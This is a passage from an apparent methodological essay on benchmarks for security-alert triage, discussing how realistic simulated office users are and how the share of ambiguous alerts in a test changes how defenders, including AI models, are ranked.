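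Lamp and colleagues then used it to rate the Caldera Human Plugin, a widely used program from the research organisation MITRE that imitates office staff. On a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as human, the plugin averaged between 0.24 and 0.31. In mid-afternoon, for example, it exchanged much less data than real people's machines. The ratings rose when they made the plugin pause for an hour after a random number of tasks.

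The neural network was not trained on simulated users, though. It was trained to distinguish workstations from unattended devices, and the plugin ran on 14 virtual machines with a server version of Linux, so the low ratings may partly reflect the machines. Some of the hours that most influenced the ratings were before dawn, when Lamp and colleagues suspect that automatic updates were running. Putting real people on the same virtual machines would help settle this, because if they also scored 0.3, the plugin would not be the problem. The method also needs testing outside one campus.

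For triage, the alerts matter more than the traffic. A more direct test would run the same detection rules on a month of real staff activity and a month of simulated activity, then compare how many alerts each rule raises per person. A company that won't share its logs might still share these counts. Researchers could then train a classifier to tell the two sets of alerts apart. If it did little better than chance, the simulated staff would be good enough for testing triage.

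Averages can hide a lack of variety. Canale measured how unevenly activity was spread among staff with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone is equally active and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. The simulated staff scored 0.05, while three comparison datasets scored between 0.25 and 0.70. Raising the simulated staff's coefficient to 0.39 did not change the ranking of the detection methods, so not every flaw in the simulated users affects how methods compare.

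Harmless rule-breaking is the behaviour most often missing. Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, noted that security datasets contained few or no examples of it, such as staff scanning the network or plugging USB sticks into sensitive machines. They suggested adding administrators who ignore procedures. Their simulated user operates the keyboard, mouse and screen from outside the machine, which keeps traces of the simulation out of the logs, but at the time it could do only simple office work.

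### Whether hard cases make a test unrepresentative

The main objection to all this is that a test full of hard cases is as artificial as one full of easy cases. Consider again defender A, who is right on 98% of separable alerts and 50% of ambiguous ones, and defender B, who is right on 92% and 80%. The redesigners make 80% of their alerts ambiguous, but in the SOC that wants to hire one of the two, only 5% are:

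| | Test | SOC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.6% | 95.6% |
| B | 82.4% | 91.4% |

B scores 23 points higher on the test but would make more mistakes in the job. Barbieri and colleagues show how much the designer's choice affects the score. They included their innocent look-alikes zero, one, two and four times, and the precision of an unchanged detection program fell from 1.00 to 0.62, 0.45 and 0.29. None of these figures is the program's true precision. *ADR* states that its benchmark is not intended to mirror how often each kind of incident occurs in production.

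The objection is right about total scores, but reporting separate scores for separable and ambiguous alerts largely resolves it. The SOC can then weight each score by its own share of that kind of alert. If two analysts grade a random sample of 300 of its alerts and find 15 ambiguous, the true share of ambiguous alerts is probably between 3% and 8%. A makes fewer mistakes than B as long as that share is below one in six, so this rough estimate is enough to choose A. The SOC might still prefer B if mistakes on ambiguous alerts do much more harm than mistakes on separable ones.

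This only works if the test's ambiguous alerts are about as hard as the SOC's, which is harder to establish. Designers tend to write puzzles with neat solutions, and defenders who expect a puzzle may be more suspicious than they would be at work. Some rules also never match innocent activity in practice, and inventing 40 innocent matches for such a rule would penalise defenders who know this. Every staged benign case should therefore have a real counterpart from a working SOC, perhaps from incident records like those behind *SIR-Bench*. Mixing in a random sample of ordinary alerts, unmarked, would make it harder to guess which cases are difficult.

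The designers also have to avoid choosing alerts because current models get them wrong. A test built from GPT-5's mistakes would rank GPT-5 below an equally good model that makes different mistakes. A discrimination index from a varied group of defenders can help identify and remove alerts that don't separate strong defenders from weak ones, but it can't show whether the remaining alerts resemble those that defenders handle at work.
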